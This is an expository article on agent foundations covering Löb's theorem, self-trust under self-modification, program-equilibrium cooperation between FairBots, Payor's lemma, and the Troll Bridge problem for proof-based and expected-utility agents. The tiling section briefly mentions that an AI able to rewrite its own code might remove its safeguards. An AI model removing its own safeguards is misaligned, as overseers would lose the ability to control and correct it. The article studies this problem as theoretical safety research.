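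Even with the reflection principle, certainty doesn't guarantee truth. In a comment under Kumar's post, Demski considers the sentence "This sentence has probability below 1". If its probability were below 1, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain of the sentence. So its probability must be 1, which makes the sentence false. An agent with these probabilities would be certain of a falsehood about itself, so it couldn't safely adopt the rule "whatever I am certain of is true".

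Giving up introspection entirely also avoids Löb's theorem, without any probabilities. Most logics of belief assume introspection, meaning that an agent that believes X also believes that it believes X. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that this assumption leads to Löb's theorem for beliefs if the agent can also entertain self-referential sentences. The standard logic of belief also has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, and Löb's theorem combined with this axiom implies that the agent believes one.

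Ahrenbach keeps the axioms that knowledge is true and that beliefs are consistent, but drops introspection, the axiom that agents believe that they believe what they believe. One of the two resulting logics adds a weaker condition, that an agent believes X only if its beliefs leave open that it *knows* X. Defenders of the standard logics could object that those logics don't contain the troublesome sentences. Ahrenbach answers that people can think such thoughts, and that game theorists already use self-reference when they define common knowledge. The first answer seems stronger, since standard logics of common knowledge are consistent. A probabilistic agent gives up less, because it can keep introspection to within a small margin.

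### Trust by expected utility

Avoiding Löb's theorem doesn't by itself show that an agent will trust its later self. Demski and colleagues try to prove that it will, partly because an AI that can rewrite its own code might otherwise remove its safeguards. On their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance. An agent that maximises expected utility can meet this definition without proving that its later self will be right.

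Demski and colleagues study two versions of UDT. One of them, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, any policy that involves self-modification can be matched by one that doesn't, with the same behaviour and the same reward. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in advance with a single calculation and never has to rely on its own later reasoning.

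UDT 1.0 chooses an action for each observation separately, without knowing what it will choose for the others. This can give it a reason to modify itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and an experimenter erases its memory of the first press and tells it which press it is on. Green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red. If it could rewire itself on the first press to press green on the second, pressing green now would be worth $10, so it would rewire itself.

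Their main theorem excludes such cases by assumption. UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, provided that:

- Each self-modification changes what the agent does after exactly one other observation, and can't force further self-modifications.
- The world is fair, meaning that a self-modifying action is worth the same as an action that looks identical from outside, given that the agent was going to take the later action anyway.
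- The agent expects the later action that looks best on its own to be part of the best joint plan as well.
- The agent is certain that it will choose by maximising expected utility, though it need not know what it will choose.
- The agent expects that leaving the later action to maximisation will be worth at least as much as the best combination of specific actions it can find now.

The proof starts from any self-modification that forces a particular later action. Fairness implies that this modification is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and some later action. The last assumption implies that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later action to maximisation, and it knows that it will maximise anyway. So it has nothing to gain by modifying itself.

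The argument has no step from "my successor proved this" to "this is true", so Löb's theorem doesn't come up. But most of the trust comes from the last assumption, which is close to the conclusion. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The follow-up note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption. If the agent may underestimate the value of its later choice by some amount, self-modification can look better by at most that amount. For trust to emerge, this error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all possible modifications at once.

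The theorem also needs an agent with expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's probabilities allow this but aren't computable. A logical inductor is computable, but its early beliefs, before it has had time to think, can be almost anything. This is a problem for UDT, which acts on what the agent would have wanted to commit to when it had only those beliefs. Demski and colleagues suggest extra conditions that might solve this, but present them as conjectures.

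### Cooperation by proof

Suppose two players face the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). Each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004, with a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of this program cooperate, but if a comment is changed in one of them, both defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever finishes.

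*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

When FairBot plays against FairBot, both programs cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) describes asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen in this game. All of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument. Let A stand for "the first FairBot cooperates" and B for "the second FairBot cooperates".

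1. From the two programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each, so PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. From these two lines, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The argument doesn't depend on the two programs being alike, so it also works if they are written in different programming languages. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, if those systems have enough in common.

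The same kind of circular reasoning made the agent in the first section take five dollars instead of ten. Here it helps, because the programs act on a proof of cooperation. If two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other defects, both end up defecting because they act on a proof of defection, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it finds proofs that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second proof requires PA plus an axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against a program that always defects only because it fails to find a proof that the program cooperates, and PA alone can't prove that no such proof exists.

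### Limited searches and uncertain opponents

No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch therefore considers FairBots that search only through proofs of up to k characters, and proves a version of Löb's theorem for them. Let p(k) be a statement about programs with limit k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then for every k above some threshold, the system proves p(k). The version of Troll Bridge for agents that are uncertain about mathematics also uses this theorem.

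The proof system must be able to represent every computable function, write the number k in roughly log k symbols, and use abbreviations. The length f(k) must grow faster than log k, with some allowance for the extra length needed to prove that another proof exists. Critch expects this extra length to be modest in practical theorem provers, in which case FairBot's limit of k characters is far more than enough. The theorem also covers pairs of different programs, if each extends its search by an amount that depends on the length of the other's code. It guarantees that a threshold exists but does not give its value.

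Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, choose one specific proof system and check the results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They settle the open problem of what happens when a FairBot with a limited search meets the program that cooperates unless it proves defection. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code turns each program into the other. Because the proof system treats the two words symmetrically, the two programs must take opposite actions. If FairBot cooperated, its opponent would be exploiting it, which is impossible, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

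Some other matches remain unsettled because one program cooperates only if its own search fails, and the other has to prove this within k characters. Whether such a short proof exists depends on an open problem about how long a proof must be to show that a system has no short proof of a contradiction. This difficulty is the bounded counterpart of PrudentBot's need for a stronger system.

Duclaux and colleagues also introduce probability, by giving each program a probability distribution over possible opponents instead of its actual opponent's code. For each candidate, their version of FairBot looks for a proof that the candidate would cooperate if it knew whom it was facing. FairBot cooperates if the total probability of the candidates for which it finds such a proof reaches a threshold. For example, with a threshold of 75%, it cooperates when the distribution gives 80% to a candidate with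 such a proof and 20% to a constant defector. This version of FairBot can therefore be exploited, because it gets 0 if its opponent turns out to be the defector.

How much the players cooperate depends on what they can observe. If each player could switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, the only pure equilibrium outcome would be mutual defection, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In experiments with eight programs, more information about opponents generally led to more cooperation, except in some narrow ranges where programs had little information. These programs are uncertain only about who their opponent is. They still rely on proofs for everything else, like the proof-based agent that faced a lottery in the previous section.

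### Payor's lemma

Uncertainty about what a known program will do is harder to handle. Suppose FairBot cooperated whenever it assigned a probability above 0.9 to its opponent cooperating. Two such programs would both cooperate if each expected cooperation, and both defect if each expected defection. Their beliefs would be accurate in either case, and without Löb's theorem nothing determines which case occurs.

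In *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025), Demski adds that Löbian cooperation is fragile even between proof-based programs. Whether two programs cooperate can depend on whether they use PA or PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, although someone confident in both systems would hardly care about the difference.

James Payor's lemma is a possible replacement. If a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. When x is "everyone in the group cooperates", *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* interprets □x → x as a claim that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. The lemma's condition is then the rule that everyone cooperates if the group can verify that it is trustworthy.

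In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, Demski replaces "proves" with "gives a probability above c", where c is a fixed number such as 0.9. Bx means "x has a probability above c". The argument needs two rules. If the system proves x, it also proves that x has probability 1. If it proves x → y, it also proves that y is at least as probable as x. The argument also assumes that the system proves B(Bx → x) → x.

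1. The system proves x → (Bx → x), which is a tautology.
2. So "Bx → x" is at least as probable as x, and the system proves Bx → B(Bx → x).
3. Together with the starting assumption, this gives Bx → x.
4. The system has now proved "Bx → x", so by the first rule it also proves B(Bx → x).
5. By the starting assumption, it proves x.

Payor's proof doesn't lower the probability bound along the way, because it relies only on implications that the system has proved. The proof of Löb's theorem has to combine an uncertain implication with an uncertain premise, and if each has a probability above 0.9, the conclusion is only guaranteed to have a probability above 0.8. Payor's proof also never requires the system to go from Bx to BBx, the step where the probabilistic version of Löb's proof broke down.

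Payor's rule also excludes the case where everyone defects because everyone expects defection. If the system gives cooperation a probability near zero and knows this, it knows that Bx is false. It is then confident of "Bx → x", because a conditional with a false premise is true. The members of the group cooperate when the system is confident of "Bx → x", so they would cooperate here too.

Kumar shows that members with different thresholds all cooperate if the group's trustworthiness is probable enough for the most cautious of them. However, the system has to prove that each member follows the rule, so the method still requires readable source code or an equivalent. A commenter under Kumar's post relaxes this requirement: the system only has to assign a fairly high probability to each member following the rule. With three members at 90% each, it can assign at least 70% probability to all three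 cooperating. Demski points out that this is a weaker kind of result, because the system proves something about the probabilities it assigns and not that the members will cooperate.

Nobody in this exchange showed that a sensible system of probabilities can satisfy the rules. Demski asked whether the rules are consistent with the ordinary laws of probability, and left the question open. Kumar argued that Christiano's probabilities satisfy them, but the argument treats certainty about a statement as equivalent to a proof of it. Demski objected by citing the self-referential sentence described earlier, which has probability 1 but is false and has no proof. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused", while standing by some of its intuitions. LessWrong's entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version only as a possibility.

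Even if the lemma holds, it doesn't provide a general way to make decisions, because the rule assumes that everyone already knows what counts as cooperating in the game. Proof-based agents have a general procedure for arbitrary decisions, which is proof search. In 2025 Demski tried to turn the rule into a similar procedure for the probabilistic case but did not find one.

### Simulation with a chance of stopping

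Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other instead of proving things about each other. Duclaux and colleagues cite Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 work as an example. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, such a program can cooperate immediately with a small probability, say 1%. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations continues for about 100 levels on average, until one simulated program cooperates without running another simulation. The program that simulated it copies this move, as does each earlier program in the chain, so both players always cooperate. Against a constant defector, the program cooperates 1% of the time. The defector therefore gets 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02 on average, when it could have had 2 by cooperating.

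This method needs no version of Löb's theorem, and it still works if the opponent acts at random. The program must be able to run its opponent's code, though it doesn't have to analyze it, and it needs enough time for simulations within simulations. The method is therefore useless against an opponent too large to simulate, whereas a proof can sometimes establish what a program will do without running it.

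## How does the Troll Bridge problem trap an agent that acts on proofs?

The circular argument that lets two FairBots cooperate can also stop a lone agent from taking a reward it could safely have had. Troll Bridge is the best-known case. When PA proves several conditionals about an action, the chicken rule doesn't settle which of them describe what would really happen if the agent took it, and Troll Bridge came out of an attempt to answer that question.

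### A conjecture about short proofs

At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant proposed a test based on proof length. If φ is false, PA may prove both "φ → ψ" and "φ → not-ψ", because a false premise implies anything. Garrabrant conjectured that if "φ → ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ → not-ψ", then ψ is what would have happened if φ had been true.

For example, 3SAT is a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas. A fairly short proof shows that if 3SAT has a fast algorithm, then so does a huge class of other problems, a situation known as P = NP. Now suppose that P ≠ NP. Then 3SAT has no fast algorithm, so the conditional "if 3SAT has a fast algorithm, then P ≠ NP" is also true in the logician's sense. But any proof of it would amount to a proof that P ≠ NP, which is presumably far longer. The test therefore picks the conditional that sounds right, which is that if 3SAT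 has a fast algorithm, then P = NP.

Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false. They looked for a counterexample, failed to find a good one, and started calling it the "trolljecture". Garrabrant left "much shorter" undefined so that a single convincing pair of sentences could refute the conjecture.

Sam Eisenstat soon found such a pair. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives the simplified version, which is the world described earlier, where action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 2 because PA doesn't prove that action 1 yields 10, and PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0".

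To refute the conjecture, Eisenstat also had to show that the opposite conditional has no short proof, and in fact it has no proof at all. PA can't prove its own consistency, and if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the sentence that makes the agent take action 1, and the agent would get 0. So PA can't prove that action 1 yields anything other than 0. According to the conjecture, then, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. But a program's choice between two actions presumably has no such influence over arithmetic.

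A defender of the conjecture might object that a missing proof is not the same as a long one, so Eisenstat also considers an agent that searches only through proofs of length up to *n*. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so raising *n* from a million to a trillion roughly doubles it. For this agent, PA can also prove that action 1 yields 10. The proof traces the agent's computation to the end, shows that it takes action 2, and concludes that the conditional is true because its premise is false. But that proof must be longer than *n*, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. So even the shortest proof of the conditional that sounds right is much longer than the proof of the one that sounds wrong.

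### The bridge and the proof

*Troll Bridge* (2019), a forum post by Abram Demski, adds a story to this example. Demski tentatively credits the story to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in this version means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent can instead wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than an explosion.

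```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent: return −10
    if A() = cross: return 10
    return 0

A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10": return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 10": return stay
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 0": return cross
    return stay
```

The payoffs are Eisenstat's with 5 subtracted and the result doubled, so the choice is equivalent, but the agent is more capable. It considers both actions and starts with the best outcome, a design that avoids spurious proofs when the agent chooses between five dollars and ten.

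Let B be the sentence "A() = cross → U() = −10", or "if the agent crosses, it gets blown up". The following argument takes place inside PA. Demski's post skips steps 3 and 4, which commenters filled in.

1. Suppose □B, that is, suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. From its code, it crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
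3. So PA proves that crossing yields −10 and also that crossing yields some other number. These can both be true only if the agent doesn't cross, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. A false premise implies anything, so PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10". This is the first sentence the agent looks for. PA can verify that the proof exists, and can read in the agent's code what happens next, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
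5. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. So PA is inconsistent.
6. The agent is crossing and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U() = −10.

Steps 2 to 6 use the supposition in step 1 to derive B, the statement that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. PA therefore proves □B → B. Löb's theorem turns a proof of □B → B into a proof of B, so PA also proves B.

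The agent therefore has a proof that crossing yields −10. If PA is consistent, the agent can't also prove that crossing yields 10 or 0, because the two proofs together would produce the contradiction in steps 3 to 5. So it doesn't cross, and gets 0.

Step 6 depends on the troll. If we replaced B with "if the agent crosses, then 1 = 2", the steps would still show that if the agent crosses, PA *proves* that 1 = 2. But to apply Löb's theorem, we would need to show that if the agent crosses, 1 *does* equal 2, and PA can't derive that from the fact that it proves 1 = 2. The argument works for B because the troll makes the payoff depend on what PA proves, so if PA is inconsistent, U() really is −10.

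The argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so an agent that acts only on proofs would stay off the bridge even if an explosion cost it only a cent. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) restates the problem with a reward of 1 for crossing safely and an unspecified negative reward for an explosion.

A commenter under Demski's post gives a shorter argument for the same conclusion. Roughly, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can prove. This is essentially Eisenstat's argument about action 1, applied to crossing. (Demski's agent would also cross if PA proved that crossing yields 0. But PA would then refute crossing, because crossing yields only 10 or −10, and steps 4 and 5 would apply.) The shorter argument doesn't suppose that PA proves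 B, which is the part of the longer argument that looks circular.

### Is the proof valid?

*Troll Bridge* makes the two suppositions in the opposite order. It first supposes that the agent crosses, then supposes □B, derives B, and applies Löb's theorem while still supposing the crossing. Near the end of the discussion, a commenter, Stuart, objects that this isn't allowed. Löb's theorem applies to what PA proves outright, and here PA has proved □B → B only on the assumption that the agent crosses.

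The general form of the mistake would be to infer "A → X" from "A → (□X → X)". This inference fails when A is the sentence □X → X itself. The premise is then a tautology, so the rule would let PA prove (□X → X) → X for every X. If X is ⊥, PA would prove (□⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to the consistency of PA, PA would have proved that it is inconsistent, which a sound PA can't do.

Stuart is right about the write-up, but the result doesn't depend on it. In the proof above, the supposition that the agent crosses comes second and is dropped before Löb's theorem is applied. Dropping it is valid because B is itself a conditional that begins "if the agent crosses", and the ordinary way to prove a conditional is to suppose its first half and derive the second. PA therefore proves □B → B with no leftover conditions. Demski uses this safer order later in the same post, in the versions of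 the argument for agents with probabilities.

The proof can suppose both step 1 and step 2, even though they can't both hold if PA is consistent. Other readers object that an agent that has proved that crossing yields −10 surely won't cross, so nothing sensible can follow from supposing that it does. But steps 3 to 5 prove that the two suppositions are incompatible unless PA is inconsistent, and the rest of the proof needs that result. Mathematicians routinely suppose two incompatible things, without believing them, to find out what their incompatibility implies. A reader who rejects this move would also have to reject a good deal of ordinary logic.

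### What the agent knows, and what it doesn't

The agent proves that crossing leads to an explosion, but it doesn't prove that it will stay off the bridge. If PA proved that the agent stays, it would also prove "A() = cross → U() = 10", since the premise would be provably false, and the agent would cross. PA would then also prove that the search succeeds and the agent crosses, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

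PA proves that the agent crosses exactly when PA is inconsistent. If the agent crosses, it gets −10, which the troll inflicts only if PA is inconsistent. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including the first sentence on the agent's list, so the agent crosses. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the agent stays.

Troll Bridge therefore differs from the failure with the two bills, where PA had refuted the premise of the absurd conditional about the ten. In Troll Bridge, PA never refutes the premise, so the chicken rule would never trigger, and adding it to Demski's agent would change nothing.

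It is easy to excuse an agent that acts only on proofs for staying off the bridge. To cross, it would have to prove that crossing is safe, which would require proving that PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. Demski accepts this and doesn't object to the decision itself.

The complaint is that the agent refuses to cross because it has proved that the bridge would blow up, not merely because it lacks a proof of safety, which would leave the outcome open. Demski gives two reasons to think something has gone wrong: the agent arguably ought to be uncertain about the result of crossing, and it reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by stepping onto a bridge. Some readers find the reasoning perfectly sane, and the disagreement is sharper over agents that can weigh a small risk of inconsistency against a reward.

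The proof establishes the implication "A() = cross → U() = −10", which is true of a consistent agent simply because the agent doesn't cross. It doesn't establish that the agent would have come to harm if it had crossed. Garrabrant's conjecture was supposed to settle whether the implication also describes what would have happened. The agent is a fixed program that doesn't cross, so asking what would happen if it did means supposing something mathematically impossible. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of what-if a "counterlogical".

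### Reasoning backward from the action

Eisenstat thinks one step in the proof is to blame. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, that step infers "the agent's proof search succeeded" from "the agent takes action 1". It corresponds to step 2 of the Troll Bridge proof. The search causes the action, so the inference goes from an effect back to its cause. This is logically valid, but people don't normally reason this way when they ask what would happen if they acted differently.

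A bystander who knew the agent's code and saw it walk onto the bridge would be right to infer that its logic is inconsistent and to expect an explosion. A commenter under Demski's post makes this point, but argues that the agent itself, while still deciding, should consider only the effects of crossing and ignore what crossing would reveal about its causes.

Causal decision theory does this by cutting the action off from its causes in a graph. On the bridge, this would mean setting the action to "cross" while leaving the proof search and the consistency of PA as they are, so U() would return 10. Eisenstat concludes that nobody has a good equivalent of this operation for logic, where the "causes" of the action include facts of arithmetic.

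*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the idea of short proofs instead. It assigns each statement a value between 0 and 1, given by *d′* / (*d* + *d′*), where *d* is the length of the statement's shortest proof and *d′* is the length of the shortest proof of its negation. If the shortest proof of a statement has 100 characters and the shortest proof of its negation has 9,900, the statement gets 0.99.

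The other change is to the axioms. In Eisenstat's example, they are PA, the assumption that PA is consistent, and the assumption that the agent takes action 1. These contradict each other, so every statement has a proof, but some proofs are much longer than others. The proof that action 1 yields 10 is short because it follows easily from the code of U(), while the proof that it yields 0 requires proving Gödel's second theorem. So the value of "U() = 10" is close to 1, which matches intuition.

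This depends on not already having Gödel's theorem available. As a commenter points out, mathematicians speed up their work by treating important theorems as axioms, and if Gödel's theorem is one of them, the contradiction is much easier to find. It seems odd for the consequences of an action to depend on which theorems someone has memorised.

Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a stronger form of the revised conjecture, which assumes that PA is sound and not just consistent. The counterexample uses an arithmetical statement X that has no short proof or short refutation, even on that assumption. Action *a* yields 10 if X is true and 0 if it is false, and action *b* yields 5. The agent takes *a* only if it finds a short proof that *a* yields 10. It finds none, so it takes *b*.

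If the agent takes *a*, it must have found a short proof that *a* yields 10, and since PA is sound, *a* does yield 10. This argument takes a few lines whether X is true or false. There is no comparably short proof that *a* yields 0, because that would require refuting X. So the method assigns high confidence to *a* yielding 10 even when X is false and *a* would yield 0. The same backward reasoning that makes a safe action look disastrous on the bridge can make a worthless action look best here.

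A commenter in the same discussion gives a reason not to ban backward reasoning altogether. Suppose that the world contains another program, written differently from the agent, whose behaviour depends on the same mathematical facts. If we replaced every copy of the agent in the world's code with the chosen action, we would miss this program. To learn what it does, the agent has to reason from its own action to the facts behind it, and from those facts to the other program's action. The commenter therefore preferred to keep the revised conjecture and accept that in Eisenstat's example action *a* "would" have yielded 10.

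## Does Troll Bridge also defeat an agent that weighs probabilities?

*Troll Bridge* includes a second version of the problem for an agent that maximises expected utility, and this agent also stays off the bridge, however good the odds are. That is harder to excuse than the same choice by an agent that acts only on proofs, because an expected utility maximiser can accept a small chance of an explosion in return for a large chance of getting across.

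### The agent and the troll

In the code below, P is the probability the agent gives to a sentence and E is its conditional expectation, so the last comparison is ordinary EDT.

```
A():
    if P(cross) = 0: return cross
    if P(stay) = 0: return stay
    if E(U | cross) > E(U | stay): return cross
    return stay

U():
    if A() = cross and P(cross) = 0: return −10
    if A() = cross: return 10
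    return 0
```

The first two lines of the agent's code are the chicken rule, with "has probability zero" in place of "PA refutes". An EDT agent needs something like them because it can't evaluate an action that it is certain not to take. Pruss (2026) gives a simple case in *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*. An agent will get $5 if a coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails, and it can either leave the coin fair or load it so that tails has a probability of 3/4. The expected value is $3 with the fair coin and $2 with the loaded one, so a perfectly rational agent leaves the coin fair. But an agent that knows it is perfectly rational gives loading the coin a probability of zero, so the conditional probability it needs to calculate the $2 is undefined.

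As one way out, Pruss considers applying decision theory only to agents that give every option a nonzero probability. The chicken rule pushes the agent towards this by making it cross if it ever becomes certain that it will not cross.

The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0. This counts as a dumb reason to cross because the agent hasn't compared crossing with any other action.

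The argument makes three assumptions about the agent's beliefs:

- They respect logic, which here means that the agent gives probability zero to every sentence that PA refutes.
- PA can prove that they respect logic.
- The agent is logically omniscient, so no proof is too long for it to take into account.

Omniscience is an idealisation, like the proof-based agent's oracle, and Demski argues that the result holds without it. If PA is consistent, the agent also gives probability one to everything PA proves. If PA is inconsistent, it refutes every sentence, so the agent gives every sentence probability zero, including the sentence that the agent crosses. The agent then crosses because P(cross) = 0, so the troll still blows up the bridge when PA is inconsistent, even though the troll's rule no longer mentions consistency.

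### The derivation

Let B again be the sentence "A() = cross → U() = −10". The argument takes place inside PA.

1. Suppose □B, that is, suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. According to its code, either P(cross) = 0, or the agent expected more from crossing than from staying.
3. Take the second possibility, where the agent compared the two expectations. Since PA proves B, it refutes "the agent crosses and gets something other than −10". The agent's beliefs respect logic, so this sentence has probability zero, and the agent's expectation for crossing is exactly −10.
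4. PA also proves, from the text of U(), that staying yields 0. So the agent expects 0 from staying, which is more than −10, and it can't have crossed because it expected more from crossing.
5. So P(cross) = 0. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.

Steps 2 to 5 derive B from the supposition in step 1, so PA proves □B → B. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B. (Step 3 is the reason for the second assumption. PA can only take that step if it can prove that the agent's beliefs respect logic.)

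The agent is now certain that if it crosses, it gets −10. The rule in its first line doesn't make it cross, provided that PA is sound and the agent gives nonzero probability to every sentence that PA doesn't refute. As with the original chicken rule, a sound PA can't refute that the agent crosses, so P(cross) is above zero. The agent therefore compares −10 with 0 and doesn't cross.

### Why good odds don't help

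Before Demski added this version to the post, a commenter, Andrew Sauer, had objected that an agent confident, but not certain, of its consistency would cross, because the expected utility would be above zero. By this reasoning, if there is a 1% chance that the agent's crossing is a faulty one, crossing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and staying is worth 0. Yet the agent values crossing at −10. Demski replied that a proof is still a proof for an uncertain agent, so once the agent has a proof of B, it is no longer uncertain about B.

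The figure of 9.8 assumes that the agent would still be 99% confident in its logic after learning that it crosses. But PA proves that the agent crosses exactly when P(cross) = 0. If P(cross) = 0, the agent's code makes it cross. Conversely, if the agent crosses, B implies an explosion, and the troll causes an explosion only when P(cross) = 0.

Suppose PA can also prove that the agent gives some probability to everything PA doesn't refute. Then P(cross) = 0 only if PA refutes crossing. In that case PA can verify its own refutation, conclude that P(cross) = 0, and so prove that the agent crosses after all, which makes PA inconsistent. An agent that gives PA a 1% chance of being inconsistent therefore has to divide its probability like this:

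| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays | 99% | 0% |
| Agent crosses | 0% | 1% |

The agent calculates the conditional expectation of crossing from the bottom row alone, where all the probability is on an explosion. The expectation is (0.01 × −10) / 0.01 = −10. It would still be −10 if the chance of inconsistency were one in a trillion instead of 1%, because that probability cancels out.

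Being certain that P(cross) was above zero would be even worse for the agent. The agent would then give probability zero to the sentence "P(cross) = 0". PA proves that the agent crosses exactly when P(cross) = 0, so it would have to give crossing probability zero too. But then P(cross) would be zero, and the agent would cross and get blown up.

The size of the loss doesn't matter either. If an explosion were only 0.000001 worse than staying, the simple calculation would favour crossing unless the agent was more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. The agent still refuses, because step 4 requires only that the explosion be worse than staying. It would refuse even if an explosion were exactly as good as staying, since it breaks ties by staying.

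In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski writes that the result would be reasonable if it applied only to agents that thought PA was probably inconsistent. But the agent refuses to cross whatever it thought beforehand. A commenter on the post suggests that the agent should consider PA probably consistent and ignore any reasoning that depends on PA being inconsistent. The agent in the table already gives PA a 99% chance of being consistent. And an agent whose beliefs respect logic can't ignore B, because B is a theorem even if PA is consistent.

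### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem, a standard thought experiment about EDT, has a similar structure. A lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose smoking is worth 1, cancer is worth −100, and 20% of smokers get cancer compared with 2% of non-smokers. An EDT agent expects 1 − 20 = −19 from smoking and −2 from abstaining, so it abstains. A CDT agent smokes, because it reasons that smoking can't give it the lesion and so adds 1 whether or not it has the lesion. Most people who accept the set-up think the CDT agent is right.

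*Troll Bridge* compares an inconsistent logic to the lesion, because the inconsistency both makes the agent cross and causes the explosion. Crossing, like smoking, does no harm by itself, but the agent avoids it because it would be a symptom of something harmful. Demski's explanation is that EDT and proof-based decision theory both evaluate an action by adding it to what the agent knows and working out what follows, as if the agent had observed the action instead of choosing it.

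Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because the original smoking lesion problem is less convincing than it looks. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the funder Open Philanthropy, Demski says that EDT and CDT do the same thing in the original but different things in Troll Bridge.

In the same conversation, Garrabrant mentions the usual reason, known as the tickle defence. The lesion must make people smoke, presumably by giving them an urge. Someone who notices the urge already has that evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. If 20% of people with the urge get cancer whether or not they smoke, an EDT agent with the urge expects −19 from smoking and −20 from abstaining, so it smokes.

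The tickle defence doesn't work on the bridge. The equivalent of noticing the urge would be finding out, before deciding, whether P(cross) is zero. If the agent could be sure that P(cross) wasn't zero, crossing would no longer be a bad sign. But the previous calculation showed that an agent sure of this would give crossing probability zero and get blown up. A smoker can learn about the urge without changing it, but this agent would change its own probabilities by becoming certain about them.

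### Is the agent making a mistake?

The same puzzle arises without arithmetic. A comment under Pruss's post takes the choice between a fair and a loaded coin and adds a one-cent bonus for being perfectly rational. An agent that is perfectly rational by nature can count on the bonus whatever it does, so the fair coin is worth $3.01 and the loaded coin $2.01. But loading the coin would show that the agent wasn't perfectly rational, so perhaps that option is worth only $2.00.

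The difference of a cent doesn't affect the choice, but the comment also adds a $10 bonus for *not* being perfectly rational. If loading the coin is a sign of irrationality, loading it is worth $12 and leaving it fair is worth $3. Loading it then seems rational, which means it isn't a sign of irrationality after all. On the bridge, the agent expects 9.8 from crossing if it keeps its confidence in its own soundness fixed when it imagines crossing, and −10 if it treats the imagined crossing as evidence that it is unsound.

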